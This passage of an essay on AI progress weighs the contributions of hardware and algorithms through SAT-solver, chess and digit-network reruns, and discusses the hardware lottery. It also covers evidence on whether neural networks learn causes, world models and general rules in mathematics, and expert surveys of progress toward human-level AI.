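Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, ran all four combinations with logic-solving programs called SAT solvers. Their old computer was a Pentium III from 1999 and their new one was a 2019 server. They took three solvers from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019, gave each the same 200 problems, and allowed 15 minutes for each problem. On average, the solvers got through this many:

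| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old solvers | 53 | 80 |
| New solvers | 94 | 191 |

The new solvers on the new computer solved 138 more problems than the old solvers on the old computer. How much of that gain is credited to each change depends on which is counted first. Switching solvers first adds 41 problems, and then switching computers adds 97. Switching computers first adds only 27, and then switching solvers adds 111.

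| Order | Credit to algorithms | Credit to hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms change first | 41 (30%) | 97 (70%) |
| Hardware changes first | 111 (80%) | 27 (20%) |
| Average of both orders | 76 (55%) | 62 (45%) |

The average is the Shapley value, which Erdil and Besiroglu used for image classifiers. Let f(a, h) be the number of problems solved, with a for the algorithm, h for the hardware, 0 for old and 1 for new. The credit to algorithms is then

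½ [f(1,0) − f(0,0)] + ½ [f(1,1) − f(0,1)]

This gives a single answer, but it hides something important. The new solvers added 41 problems by themselves and the new computer added 27, which makes only 68. The other 70, about half the gain, appeared only when both had changed. This interaction is

f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0)

and the Shapley value gives half of it to each side. Two changes that had nothing to do with each other could produce exactly the same 55 to 45 split.

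The gain from newer hardware also varied widely between programs. The 1996 solver Grasp solved 73 problems on the old computer and only 76 on the new one, despite twenty years of hardware progress. Siege, from 2003, went from 37 to 93. MapleSat19, which won a 2019 solving competition, did best on the new computer but worst of the three new solvers on the old one. Fichte and colleagues suspect that its developers had tuned it closely to modern machines.

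For still older methods, the comparison used programs that the computer scientist Donald Knuth wrote to represent different periods. On the 2019 computer, Knuth's version of the basic 1962 method solved 4 problems, or 45 with a preprocessing step that simplifies each problem. His version of the method that became dominant in the late 1990s solved 98 without preprocessing.

The experiment probably understates what hardware can do. Each solver could use only 512 megabytes of memory, even on a server with 128 gigabytes, and none could use more than one processor. The new solvers on the new computer also solved nearly all 200 problems, so a harder set might have shown a larger interaction between hardware and algorithms. The result helps show how to divide credit between the two, but it has little bearing on general intelligence because a SAT solver does only one kind of search.

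### Chess in both directions

Hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, limited the number of positions that Stockfish 8, one of the strongest conventional chess programs, could examine. It still played at Kasparov's level, an Elo rating of about 2,850, with 68 MIPS of computing power, while an ordinary 486 desktop computer from 1994 had about 70. Moravec estimated that Deep Blue's chips did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, which is about 44,000 times as much computing power as Stockfish 8 needed. But Deep Blue was unusually inefficient. Hippke estimates the general gain from better chess algorithms at 100- to 1,000-fold, and less on very slow machines, where no program can do much.

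Hippke found that Leela Chess Zero, which relies on a neural network, would reach a rating of about 3,000 on a 200-megahertz Pentium. Stockfish 8 needs only about half the compute to play as well. Training the network takes orders of magnitude more compute than running it, so nobody in the 1990s could have produced the weights, even though a desktop computer of the time could have run the network.

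For the reverse test, described in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), Hippke ran Rebel 6, from one of the strongest families of chess programs of the 1980s and 1990s, on a modern computer. It lost all 1,000 games against Stockfish, which was too one-sided a result to show how far behind it was. Hippke therefore compared the 2013 and 2021 versions of Stockfish. The older version needed 32 times the compute to match the newer one, while good home processors had become about eight times as fast. Algorithms therefore contributed five doublings and hardware three, which makes algorithms responsible for 63 per cent of the combined gain, counted in doublings.

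The eightfold faster processor raised the old version's rating by 189 points. This is half the gap between the two versions on an independent rating list and 30 per cent of the gap in Stockfish's own tests, so Hippke credits algorithms with the remaining 50 to 70 per cent. These percentages come from changing the hardware first. Changing the algorithms first could give different percentages, because faster hardware adds less as a program gets stronger. For Houdini 3, a program from about 2013, doubling the positions it examined per move from 2,000 to 4,000 added about 300 points, but doubling from 2 million to 4 million added only 79. A fixed percentage would therefore be misleading, according to the discussion of Hippke's test, because the share depends on how many years separate the two programs.

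Hippke's second test answered a request from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who had offered up to $10,000 for experiments on this question. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, Christiano wanted to know whether newer programs are better on any machine or only better at using large ones. He later worked out from Hippke's graphs that someone trying to win the 1995 computer championship would have saved about 50-fold with modern algorithms and well over 1,000-fold with modern hardware. But someone trying to play at the level of 2015 could hardly do it at all with the old algorithms. Hardware therefore gets most of the credit for reaching an old level of play, while algorithms get most of it for reaching a recent one.

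Chess is as narrow as SAT solving, but this last point probably applies beyond both. People who ask whether old algorithms would have worked on modern machines usually mean whether they would do what today's systems do, and old methods look worst by that standard.

### The 1989 digit network

Andrej Karpathy tried something similar with a neural network in 2022. In 1989 LeCun and colleagues had trained a small convolutional network to read handwritten digits from postal codes. Training its 9,760 weights on 7,291 tiny images took three days on a Sun workstation. Karpathy rebuilt the network with modern software and trained it on a laptop in 90 seconds, about 3,000 times as fast. His version misread 82 of 2,007 test digits, compared with 102 for the original, but he had to use similar images because the 1989 ones seem to be lost.

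The faster machine did not improve accuracy, because the same program does the same calculations at any speed. Training was slower on a data-centre graphics chip, the best hardware available, than on the laptop, because the network was so small and learned from one image at a time.

Karpathy then added newer methods one by one. Replacing the formula for measuring errors made the test result slightly worse, at 87 mistakes, and a modern optimiser brought that down to 72. Shifting the training images by up to one pixel, so that the network rarely saw exactly the same picture, reduced it to 43. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, and a simpler activation function reduced it to 32. In a separate run, Karpathy kept the 1989 methods but used 50,000 images, and finally he combined the two changes. The mistakes make another two-by-two table, this time with data in place of hardware:

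| | 7,291 images | 50,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 methods | 82 | 54 |
| Modern methods | 32 | 24 |

The methods removed 50 mistakes if they came first and 30 if they came second, an average of 40, or 69 per cent of the 58. The interaction is −20. New solvers and new computers had made each other more effective, whereas the benefits of better methods and more images partly overlapped, because both stopped the network from memorising its training set. A Shapley value would not show whether two factors reinforce each other or overlap either.

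Training with the modern methods would have taken almost 12 days on the 1989 workstation, nearly four times as long as the original run. Training with the old methods on 50,000 images would have taken about 30 times as long as the original, or three months.

Reading digits is a narrow task, but backpropagation and convolution are general methods, so this rerun is more relevant to AGI than the tests on chess and SAT solvers. It shows that the 1989 network was poorly trained even for its size, but not what the 1989 methods would do in a network a million times larger. Karpathy thought that further large gains would need a bigger network, and that several later inventions matter only in large networks, because they keep training stable. He also tried a transformer of about the same size, and it did worse than the old convolutional network. Erdil and Besiroglu cite this as a sign that some newer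 methods are adaptations to bigger computers.

### Six fields, mostly before deep learning

Researchers have rarely run old algorithms on new machines and new algorithms on old ones, so most comparisons rely on historical records. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) compiled these records for SAT solving, chess and Go, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, optimisation and machine learning. Where possible, Grace estimated the contribution of faster hardware and subtracted it from the total improvement. Algorithms typically contributed 50 to 100 per cent as much as hardware. Chess programs gained about 50 rating points a year over four decades, and Go programs gained about one stone (the unit of handicap) a year over three. Hardware accounted for roughly half of the improvement in both games.

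Subtraction is much less reliable than a swap. A Swedish chess rating list moved to faster computers in 2008, just as a much stronger program, Rybka 3, took the lead. Ratings jumped, and Grace had to use other rating lists to estimate roughly how much of the jump came from the hardware and how much from the new program. For factoring, Grace couldn't separate the effects of hardware and algorithms at all.

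The choice of fields matters too. Grace warns that people tend to write about algorithms that are improving quickly, and that qualities we can easily measure may improve faster than those we can't. A much broader survey, by Sherry and Thompson in 2021, supports the first worry. According to *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (2026), it covered 113 standard computing problems and found that algorithms had improved at least as fast as Moore's law for 30 to 43 per cent of them, but had barely improved for around half. Later research found that about half of such problems already have algorithms whose running time grows as slowly with problem size as is theoretically possible.

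In tests of old and new optimisation software, hardware and algorithms contributed almost equally to the speedup. Erdil and Besiroglu report that Thorsten Koch and colleagues ran solvers from 2001 and 2020 on old and new computers. Hardware had become about 20 times as fast, while algorithms had improved about 9-fold for linear programming and 50-fold for mixed-integer linear programming.

None of this is a good guide to general intelligence. In the machine learning that Grace surveyed, gains in percentage accuracy diminished steeply, except for then-recent progress on some vision tasks. AI Impacts, a research group, later added a note to its summary that the findings stop in 2013 and that machine learning had sped up since. The clearest reason for caution is Go, where programs improved by about a stone a year for thirty years before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, three years after Grace's report.

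### Older networks at modern size

Some researchers have tested older kinds of neural network at a scale that was impractical when they were invented. In 2010 Dan Cireşan, Schmidhuber and colleagues used graphics cards to train large fully connected networks, the simplest kind, by ordinary backpropagation with slightly distorted copies of the training images. The best one misread 0.35 per cent of a standard set of handwritten digits, a record at the time. On this task, an idea from the 1980s needed little more than a faster machine and a way to make more data to perform this well.

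Plain networks didn't get nearly as far with photographs. In 2023 Gregor Bachmann, Sotiris Anagnostidis and Thomas Hofmann trained them with modern techniques and much more data, and reached 58 per cent on a relabelled version of ImageNet. AlexNet, a convolutional network, had reached about 63 per cent on the original labels in 2012. The plain networks kept improving with scale, as Branwen would expect, but convolution had improved results more than a decade of faster chips had.

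Recurrent networks such as the LSTM bear more directly on AGI because they can be used as language models, which can do many different things. But an LSTM makes poor use of modern machines because what it keeps in memory depends partly on what it has already stored. It can't process a word until it has finished the one before, so a graphics chip that could do thousands of calculations at once sits partly idle.

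*Were RNNs All We Needed?* (2024) removes this dependence, so that the decision about what to keep depends only on the current word. Each update of the memory h then has the form

hₜ = aₜ hₜ₋₁ + bₜ

where the network can calculate every a and b in advance. This allows it to merge neighbouring steps:

h₂ = a₂a₁ h₀ + (a₂b₁ + b₂)

Two updates can be combined into one of the same form, so merging pairs, then pairs of pairs, processes a passage of 1,024 words in about 10 rounds instead of 1,024 steps. In small experiments on a range of tasks, the simplified LSTM performed about as well as much newer designs.

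In 2025 Hochreiter, one of the LSTM's inventors, and his group trained an LSTM-style language model with 7 billion weights on 2.3 trillion tokens. It did about as well as other models of similar size. This model too uses a version of the LSTM's memory that a chip can process in parallel. So a recurrent network can work at modern scale, but only after its designers gave up part of the original LSTM design and borrowed what others had learned from transformers. Scaling experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that an unmodified LSTM would need hundreds of times as much compute as a transformer.

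### Why good ideas waited

Gwern Branwen's *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise* argues that the field didn't sooner develop modernised versions of old ideas that work this well because testing ideas was too expensive. Researchers had plenty of ideas, including some that later proved essential, but they couldn't tell which were good without trying them. Someone who already knew the right techniques could have produced impressive demonstrations on the supercomputers of the time, but finding those techniques would have taken many failed attempts on the same machines.

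Branwen describes an epistemic trap. While computers are slow, methods with built-in knowledge beat general ones, as in Sutton's examples, so general methods attract little money or effort, which keeps them looking bad. Meanwhile, hardware keeps getting cheaper. Eventually a single graphics card is enough both to experiment and to set records, and a method that had seemed hopeless succeeds almost at once. On this account, having backpropagation in the 1950s or convolution in the 1970s would have changed little. Branwen mentions that residual connections, the shortcuts that make very deep networks trainable, appeared in the 1980s and had no effect until people reinvented them in 2015.

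Faster training allows much more trial and error. A researcher with one workstation could try about 120 variations of the digit network a year when each run took three days, but could try 350,000 on a laptop that finishes a run in 90 seconds.

AlexNet is a larger example of the same point. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that training it took 4.7 × 10¹⁷ operations, which would have taken LeCun's workstation about 60,000 years. The fastest supercomputer of 1997, ASCI Red, could do about 10¹² operations a second, so at a third of its peak speed it could have trained AlexNet in 16 days. But it cost around $50 million and belonged to the US nuclear weapons programme, and nobody was going to spend years of its time on failed neural network experiments. In 2012 Krizhevsky could train the network in less than a week on two graphics cards that cost about $500 each. He also had a million labelled photographs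 to train it on, which didn't exist in 1997.

Branwen is probably right about the 1950s and 1970s, but the claim that no other history was possible is too strong for the 1990s. Karpathy's improvements would have cut mistakes by 60 per cent in less than two weeks on a 1989 workstation. Dropout took another 23 years to appear, and slow computers can't be the whole reason when a test of it would have taken so little computer time. Perhaps somebody would have found it much sooner if more people had been working on neural networks.

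### The hardware lottery

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) also attributes the late success of neural networks to hardware, but emphasises the type of hardware more than its speed. An idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks did poorly for decades because they rely on multiplying large matrices. Ordinary processors handle varied, complicated instructions well but are poor at this task, because they have to move data through a narrow channel to memory. Neural networks later succeeded because chips designed for video games happened to suit them. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later another team did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

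LeCun (2019), in *Deep Learning Hardware*, agrees that the available hardware and software greatly influenced neural network research. Hooker worries mainly about future methods. A new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two or three years to develop, so companies build for methods that already sell. Capsule networks, which Hinton and colleagues designed to track how the parts of an object fit together, are one example of a method that could lose out. They ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on graphics chips and TPUs.

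*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) extends the worry to text diffusion, in which a model refines a whole passage at once instead of writing it word by word. Text diffusion is a weaker example because these models usually contain a transformer and run well on the same chips. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) argues that researchers can also influence hardware, because writing algorithms for chips that don't exist yet gives manufacturers a reason to make them.

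If Branwen is right, cheap computing of almost any kind should eventually let researchers find the good ideas, and several different designs should work once they are large enough. If Hooker is right, the ideas that succeed should be those that fit the chips, and different chips would have favored different ideas. The revived recurrent networks fit both predictions, because the old idea worked at scale, but only after researchers reshaped it to suit the hardware.

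The history of AI before deep learning supports Branwen's view. Symbolic AI had well-suited hardware in the 1980s, when companies sold computers built specially for Lisp, the field's preferred programming language. Branwen read through the old journals and found that the software was excellent but the AI was weak. Deep learning, by contrast, produced remarkably good results even though graphics chips were very hard to program. If fit with the available tools had mattered most, symbolic AI should have done better and neural networks worse.

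Hooker doesn't discuss graphical models, but the hardware lottery argument could apply to them, since their sampling methods run poorly on graphics chips. This mismatch may have slowed their progress since 2012. But ordinary processors suited them fairly well, and in the 1990s and 2000s they received more attention from the field than neural networks did. The hardware lottery doesn't explain why they still couldn't learn from raw images and sound.

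### Research that nobody did

Two-by-two tests can't settle this disagreement, because they use old programs as they were when people stopped working on them. We can run the 2003 siege solver from the SAT comparison on a 2019 computer, but not the program its author might have written after 16 more years with increasingly fast machines. For graphical models, the test would need a program that thousands of researchers had improved for a decade, with purpose-built chips and the budgets that went to deep learning, and no such program exists. Hooker concedes that it is hard to work out whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

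Tests on modern machines can include only the old programs that survive in working form. When Fichte and colleagues looked for solvers from around 2000, they found that siege's source code was apparently lost and that BerkMin, another leading program of the time, would no longer run. Ideas that were dropped early through bad luck are even less likely to have left a program to test.

The successful reruns have the opposite problem of relying on hindsight. Karpathy could halve the 1989 network's mistakes in a few steps because other people had spent 33 years learning which changes helped. The researchers who made the LSTM parallel had already seen parallelism help transformers succeed. These results are good evidence that better versions of the old designs were possible, but not of how long anyone would have taken to find them.

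## Whether neural networks learn objects, causes and rules

Critics of deep learning expected networks to learn associations but not causes, to have no stable concept of an object, and to fail at reasoning with general rules. Some of these predictions were precise enough to test on existing networks, and some of those have held up much better than others.

### Causes in the training data

Language models are trained on text that includes reports of experiments, as Pearl accepted in 2023, so neither his 2018 criticism of curve fitting nor the causal hierarchy theorem settles what they can learn about causes. Many of these models also act and observe the results. For example, a coding agent does a small experiment when it changes one line of a program and reruns the tests.

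Such a model can learn about causes even though it still trains by prediction. Suppose doctors assigned a treatment by tossing a coin. A model that accurately predicts how often treated and untreated patients recovered has learned the treatment's average effect, because only the coin decided who got it. The prediction that curve fitting could never get past association was therefore wrong, at least for systems with this kind of data. This does not show how much a given model has learned about causes, since it could memorise the result of every published trial and still predict new ones very badly.

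### A theorem about adapting to change

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that if an agent makes the best decision after every change in a large set of changes to its environment, its decisions alone are enough to reconstruct a causal model of everything that affects its success. The result holds however the agent works internally.

Suppose a program predicts whether greenhouse plants have wilted and scores a point for each correct answer. In its records, dry soil and wilting go together. Perhaps plants wilt because nobody waters them, or perhaps gardeners stop watering plants that have already wilted. We now tell the program that we have changed the greenhouse: with probability p we stopped watering a plant, and otherwise we replaced it with a healthy one. If unwatered plants wilt 80 per cent of the time, the share of wilted plants is 0.8p. The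 best prediction switches from "healthy" to "wilted" when this share passes one half:

0.8p = 0.5, so p = 0.625

We can find the 0.8 without knowing it beforehand by raising p until the program changes its answer, which happens at 0.625, and then dividing 0.5 by 0.625. A similar test on plants that we kept watering, this time with wilted replacements, might give 0.1. The difference shows that watering affects wilting, because both tests would have given the same figure if the gardeners' habits had explained the whole pattern. The program's answers contain a causal model, even though each answer is only "healthy" or "wilted".

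When a program makes slightly worse decisions, the model we infer from them is slightly less accurate. If the program's expected score can be up to 0.05 below the best possible, it may switch anywhere between p = 0.59 and p = 0.66, and we would estimate the 0.8 as between 0.76 and 0.84. For small shortfalls, the error grows in proportion to the shortfall.

The assumptions are demanding. The agent must cope with changes to every environment variable, and with random mixtures of those changes, without retraining, although it knows what has changed, which makes its task easier. The best decision must depend on the environment. The decision must also not affect the environment, just as a prediction about a plant doesn't affect the plant, though Richens and Everitt expect that they could remove this condition. The result also has rare exceptions, such as when a variable changes how widely the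 results vary but never their average, and so never affects the best decision.

Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had some treatment. To judge their risks reliably from the first day, the doctor must know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms. A medical AI would need the same knowledge to do the job equally well.

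This result supports Pearl's belief that a robust general intelligence needs a causal model. It also helps the other side, because it means that a deep network that adapts well enough has such a model, even if nobody built one in. But the theorem doesn't show that any existing network adapts this well. Richens and Everitt add that an agent can't learn a causal model, and so can't adapt, if its training data don't determine which model is right. We have to test a network in unfamiliar situations to find out what it has learned about causes.

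### Testing language models on causes

Tests in 2023 started a continuing dispute over whether language models learn causes. Emre Kıcıman and colleagues gave GPT-4 the names of two variables, such as altitude and temperature, and asked which one causes the other. It was right 97 per cent of the time, about 13 points better than the best methods that analyse measurements. But GPT-4 saw only the names, and many books say that it is colder at high altitude. Matej Zečević and colleagues called such models "causal parrots" because they may only repeat causal statements from their training text.

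Zhijing Jin and colleagues wrote tests that are harder to answer from memory. One of them, CLadder, supplied a causal graph and probabilities, then asked yes-or-no questions about them. GPT-4 got 62 per cent right, or 70 per cent when its instructions set out a procedure to follow. Guessing would get about 50 per cent. GPT-4 did no better with familiar variables than with made-up words.

Another test by Jin and colleagues replaced the variables with letters. For example, a model might be told that A and B each correlate with C but not with each other, and that nothing else is involved, then asked whether A causes C. The answer is yes, because the only possible arrangement is that A and B both cause C. If C caused both, or if the influence ran from one through C to the other, A and B would also correlate, barring an exact cancellation. The 17 models tested, including GPT-4, did little better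 than guessing. Extra training on such questions raised some models' scores, but the scores fell again when the researchers renamed the variables or reworded the questions.

*Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) attributes most of the apparent causal reasoning of GPT-4-era models to causal knowledge in their training text. The models scored much lower on its test, which used questions about recent articles that were probably not in their training data, than on older tests.

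In July 2025, Kacper Kadziolka and Saber Salehkaleybar gave the letter questions to reasoning models from OpenAI (the o-series) and DeepSeek, which did considerably better than earlier models. Splitting each question into stages raised the scores to nearly three times those of a conventional approach. This makes sense because nobody can answer the question about A, B and C from memory, but a model that writes out the possible arrangements can rule them out one at a time.

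The dispute has continued anyway. *RAudit* (2026) describes a test of whether models keep a correct causal judgement after being told that an expert or most people disagree. It scores the rejection of bad causal claims separately from the acceptance of good ones, because a model that rejected everything would otherwise look careful. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (October 2026) is a case study of why it is hard to generate fair questions by program, and it cites earlier work in which simple features of a question predicted benchmark answers.

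"Causal parrot" was a fair description of GPT-4 on unfamiliar problems, but it fits later models less well. It was never a very precise prediction, because nobody agreed on how much success with new problems would refute it. A model learns that smoking causes cancer by reading it, which is much how most people learned it.

### Networks that train on simulated causes

Prior-data fitted networks, which combine causal methods with deep learning, take a whole table of data as input and make estimates from it. *Temporal Causal Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Panel Data with Learned Reliability Signals* (2026) explains how one of them, CausalPFN, learns to estimate the effects of treatments. A program creates structural causal models and uses them to generate tables of, say, patients, treatments and outcomes. Because the program has the equations, it can also calculate how each patient would have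 done with and without the treatment. A transformer estimates the effect from the table, and training adjusts its weights according to the error. After training on tables from a great many of these causal models, the transformer can estimate effects from a real table without further training.

*Amortizing Causal Sensitivity Analysis via Prior Data-Fitted Networks* (2026) writes the basic training objective for such networks as an average over simulated worlds, which in simplified form is

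L(θ) = E[−log q(Y | X, D)]

Here D is the table, X describes a new case, Y is that case's outcome, q is the probability the network gives to Y, and θ stands for the network's weights. Language models minimise the same loss, with the preceding text in place of the table. For causal questions, Y becomes the outcome under a chosen action.

These networks don't escape the causal hierarchy theorem. Take the two towns with identical medical records, where treating everybody would cure half the patients in one and three quarters in the other. A network that had trained on equal numbers of both would do best by answering

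0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.625

and would be wrong in both towns, however many records it read. The assumptions that Pearl would write into a graph are still there, but they are now in the choice of worlds to simulate.

A user may not notice this, because before *Temporal Causal Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, networks of this kind gave a single estimate with no warning when the data couldn't determine the answer. Both 2026 papers try to improve on that, the second by estimating how far an unmeasured factor could change the result. Some early versions also covered only very small causal models. *Do-PFN* (2025) mentions one that was limited to three variables.

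Researchers have used causal models even to train networks for ordinary prediction. According to *Foundation Models for Causal Inference via Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025), TabPFN, which predicts entries in tables and isn't meant for causal questions, was trained on data generated by structural causal models and outperformed earlier methods on several benchmarks. Pearl proposed in 2018 that a person supply the causal graph and a neural network estimate the quantities. In these systems the network does both, but causal models generate all its training data. So deep networks can do causal inference, and Pearl's mathematics has been useful for training them.

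### Objects and the state of the world

Constantin's test for a concept was that it stays the same when the raw data change. In 2021 Gabriel Goh and colleagues at OpenAI found something close to this in CLIP, a network trained on pictures and their captions. One unit responded to photographs of spiders, drawings of Spider-Man and the written word "spider", which have almost no pixels in common. But responding to written words as well as images also caused mistakes. When the researchers stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod.

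Board games allow a stricter test because researchers always know the true state of the board. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small GPT-style model on lists of Othello moves, with no description of the rules or the board. They trained a second network, called a probe, to work out the board position from the first network's internal activity. The probe got 1.7 per cent of squares wrong, compared with 26 per cent when the first network was untrained.

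A probe might find information that the network never uses, so Li and colleagues also altered the network's internal activity so that it represented a disc as the other colour. Its predictions of legal moves changed to match, even for boards that could not arise in a real game. Richens and Everitt consider this much like having a causal model.

Other networks predict well despite having a very poor model of the world. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Nearly every turn one network suggested was legal, but the map implied by its directions had streets that don't exist, some of them running over others. When the researchers closed 1 per cent of the streets, the network's accuracy fell from nearly 100 per cent to 67 per cent. A network trained on random routes instead of sensible ones coped much better with detours, probably because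 it had seen far more of the ways streets connect.

In 2025 Vafa and colleagues did a similar experiment with planets. Their transformer predicted orbits accurately, but when they trained it a little further to predict the forces on the planets, the law that best fitted its predictions looked nothing like Newton's. It had apparently learned shortcuts that worked for little besides predicting orbits.

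There is a mathematical reason to expect better models from systems that pursue distant goals. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that an agent's choices between goals reveal the probabilities of its environment. Suppose an agent will press a button 100 times, and we ask it to make a lamp light either at most 30 times or more than 30 times, whichever it prefers. It can't control the lamp, so a competent agent picks the likelier goal. Varying the 30 until the agent changes its choice shows roughly how often the lamp lights. For an event with true probability P, the error in the probability that we recover is at most

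√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where n is the number of steps in the longest goals the agent can handle, and δ is the largest fraction by which its chance of success falls short of the best possible. If P is 0.5, n is 51 and δ is 0, the error is at most 0.1. If the agent manages only half the best possible success rate, the limit rises to 0.14. For an event with a probability of 0.01, a perfect agent's limit is 0.02, twice the probability itself, so even a capable agent may know next to nothing about rare events.

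Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent that optimizes only for the immediate result of its next action need not have a model. They tested the method in a small simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The recovered model became more accurate as the agent learned to handle longer goals, even though the agent still failed completely at some of them.

The proof assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can observe it fully, and that its rules never change. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to environments the agent can only partly observe. Neither result shows that an agent uses its model to plan. A model that is good enough for new goals may also fail when the environment changes. If the lights and the heating in a building always go off together, an agent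 can pursue any goal there without knowing which one controls the other, until somebody rewires the building.

The strong prediction that networks would not represent objects or the state of the world has failed. The weaker prediction, that these representations would be brittle, held for the taxi and planet networks, which were small and trained on narrow data. For the largest language models, the weaker prediction is too vague to test. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people apply the term "world model" to learned simulators, video generators and much else, and that even an agent's way of choosing actions can be regarded as containing one. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) calls world modelling a crucial missing piece for agents built on language models and tries to supply it by training a language model to simulate the agents' surroundings; if this works,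 what the agents lacked was a kind of training.

### General rules in mathematics

Mathematics gives the clearest evidence, because a single exception refutes a statement about all numbers. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers by an unreleased model, with solutions or partial solutions to 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count only 78 of the 372 results as counterexamples, which a program might find by looking through cases. Most of the others prove or disprove a universal statement by general argument. One proves that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros in a region that contains infinitely many points, so checking cases could not have established it.

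About 45 per cent of the papers came with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) uses Fermat's Last Theorem to explain what a Lean check covers. The theorem is about whole numbers, so one might write it in Lean as "for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ". Lean accepts this as a meaningful statement, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would reject any proof of it, but Lean can't check whether a statement is the one its writer intended.

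The code could still prove something other than what the paper is about. Xena counts about 38 such cases among the 290 results with Lean code. For example, the paper on Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, has code for one of its corollaries but not for the conjecture itself. OpenAI never said that the code covered every main theorem. Excluding all 38 leaves about 250 checked results, far more than one would expect from a system that could not handle "for all" and "there exists".

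### How much the proof checker contributes

Gary Marcus objects that Lean is a symbolic program, the kind of tool he has long said neural networks need. In *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (Marcus, 2026), he complains that OpenAI didn't disclose its procedure, so the model might have written its proofs in one go or been corrected repeatedly by Lean. He allows that the system could be a legitimate step toward AGI, but it could also be a clever use of Lean and artificial training data with no wider application.

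Marcus's case is stronger for the Riemann hypothesis. He points out in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026) that the proof took months of guidance from an exceptional mathematician. It also relied on Lean and on mathlib, a library of over two million lines of formal mathematics that people had built over years. Medicine and business have nothing like it. He compares the result to Deep Blue's brute-force win at chess.

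But a checker such as Lean can only confirm that each step of a proof is legal, and nearly all legal steps lead nowhere. If a proof has 200 steps and there are ten legal choices at each, there are 10²⁰⁰ possible sequences, and all of them would pass the checker. Something else has to choose the steps that lead to the theorem, and brute force can't do it. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly convert to between 1 and 20 million tokens. Even the higher figure is only a tenth of the number of positions that Deep Blue examined in a second. So the network must have been choosing its steps very well, whatever part Lean played in training it.

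Work without Lean also provides direct evidence. In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model attempted the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students that requires full written proofs. Scientific American reported that it worked without tools or the internet for two sessions of four and a half hours each. Three former medallists graded its proofs at 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal, and only 26 of the 630 human contestants scored higher. Asher (2025) noted on a forum for Lean users that the model had not used Lean. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* describes the team's method as general-purpose reinforcement learning on tasks that are hard to check, instead of formal verification.

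The contest had only six problems, each with a known solution. OpenAI's *first proof submissions*, a later effort on research-level problems, was a less controlled test. For some problems people picked the best of a few attempts, but another neural network, ChatGPT, helped to verify the proofs.

More than half the papers in the October release had no Lean code, and OpenAI said it would add more code as it obtained it. For those papers at least, the written proof evidently came before any complete formal one. A few days later, *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026), by a group of mathematicians who specialise in formal proof, described AI as remarkably good at proving theorems "both formally and informally". OpenAI soon withdrew three of the released papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. Checkers do make the results more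 reliable, as they do for human mathematicians.

Some systems fit Marcus's description better. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes AxiomProver, which translates each problem into Lean, develops the proof there and has a separate program verify every step. It combines neural and symbolic methods by design, and it has solved open research problems in about a day. Marcus was right that such hybrids would work well, but his stronger prediction, that neural networks could not reason with general rules unless a symbolic system did it for them, has failed.

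## Whether the measured gains are steps toward general intelligence

A neural network that reasons with general rules in mathematics brings AI closer to AGI only if that ability carries over to other kinds of work. The same is true of a lower loss or a cheaper training run. People have therefore tried to measure the distance to human ability more directly, beginning with surveys.

### Asking experts how far AI has come

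From 2012 to 2017, Hanson asked researchers in different subfields of AI what fraction of the distance from its starting point to human-level ability their subfield had covered in twenty years. His own answer for work on probability was 5 to 10 per cent, and a few others with twenty years in that field roughly agreed. He asked about each field as people had conceived it twenty years earlier, because with hindsight one can always define a field around whatever succeeded.

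AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* converts such answers into dates. If a field covered a fraction f of the distance in y years, the whole distance takes y/f years at the same speed. We then subtract the y years already spent, and the years between the answer and 2020, the date from which AI Impacts counts:

wait from 2020 = y/f − y − (2020 − year of the answer)

An answer of 5 per cent in 2012 gives 400 − 20 − 8, or 372 years, the median for Hanson's survey. A larger AI Impacts survey of machine-learning researchers in 2016, with 107 usable answers, gave a median of 36 years. A researcher with ten years in the field who put progress at 20 per cent would imply that figure, since 50 − 10 − 4 = 36.

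Experience seems to explain part of the difference. In the 2016 survey, the median wait was 24 years for people with less than ten years in their field, 86 for those with at least ten, and 142 for those with at least twenty, though that last group had only eight people. Newcomers may have overestimated the progress they had seen, or most of the progress may have been recent. Two thirds of respondents thought their field was speeding up.

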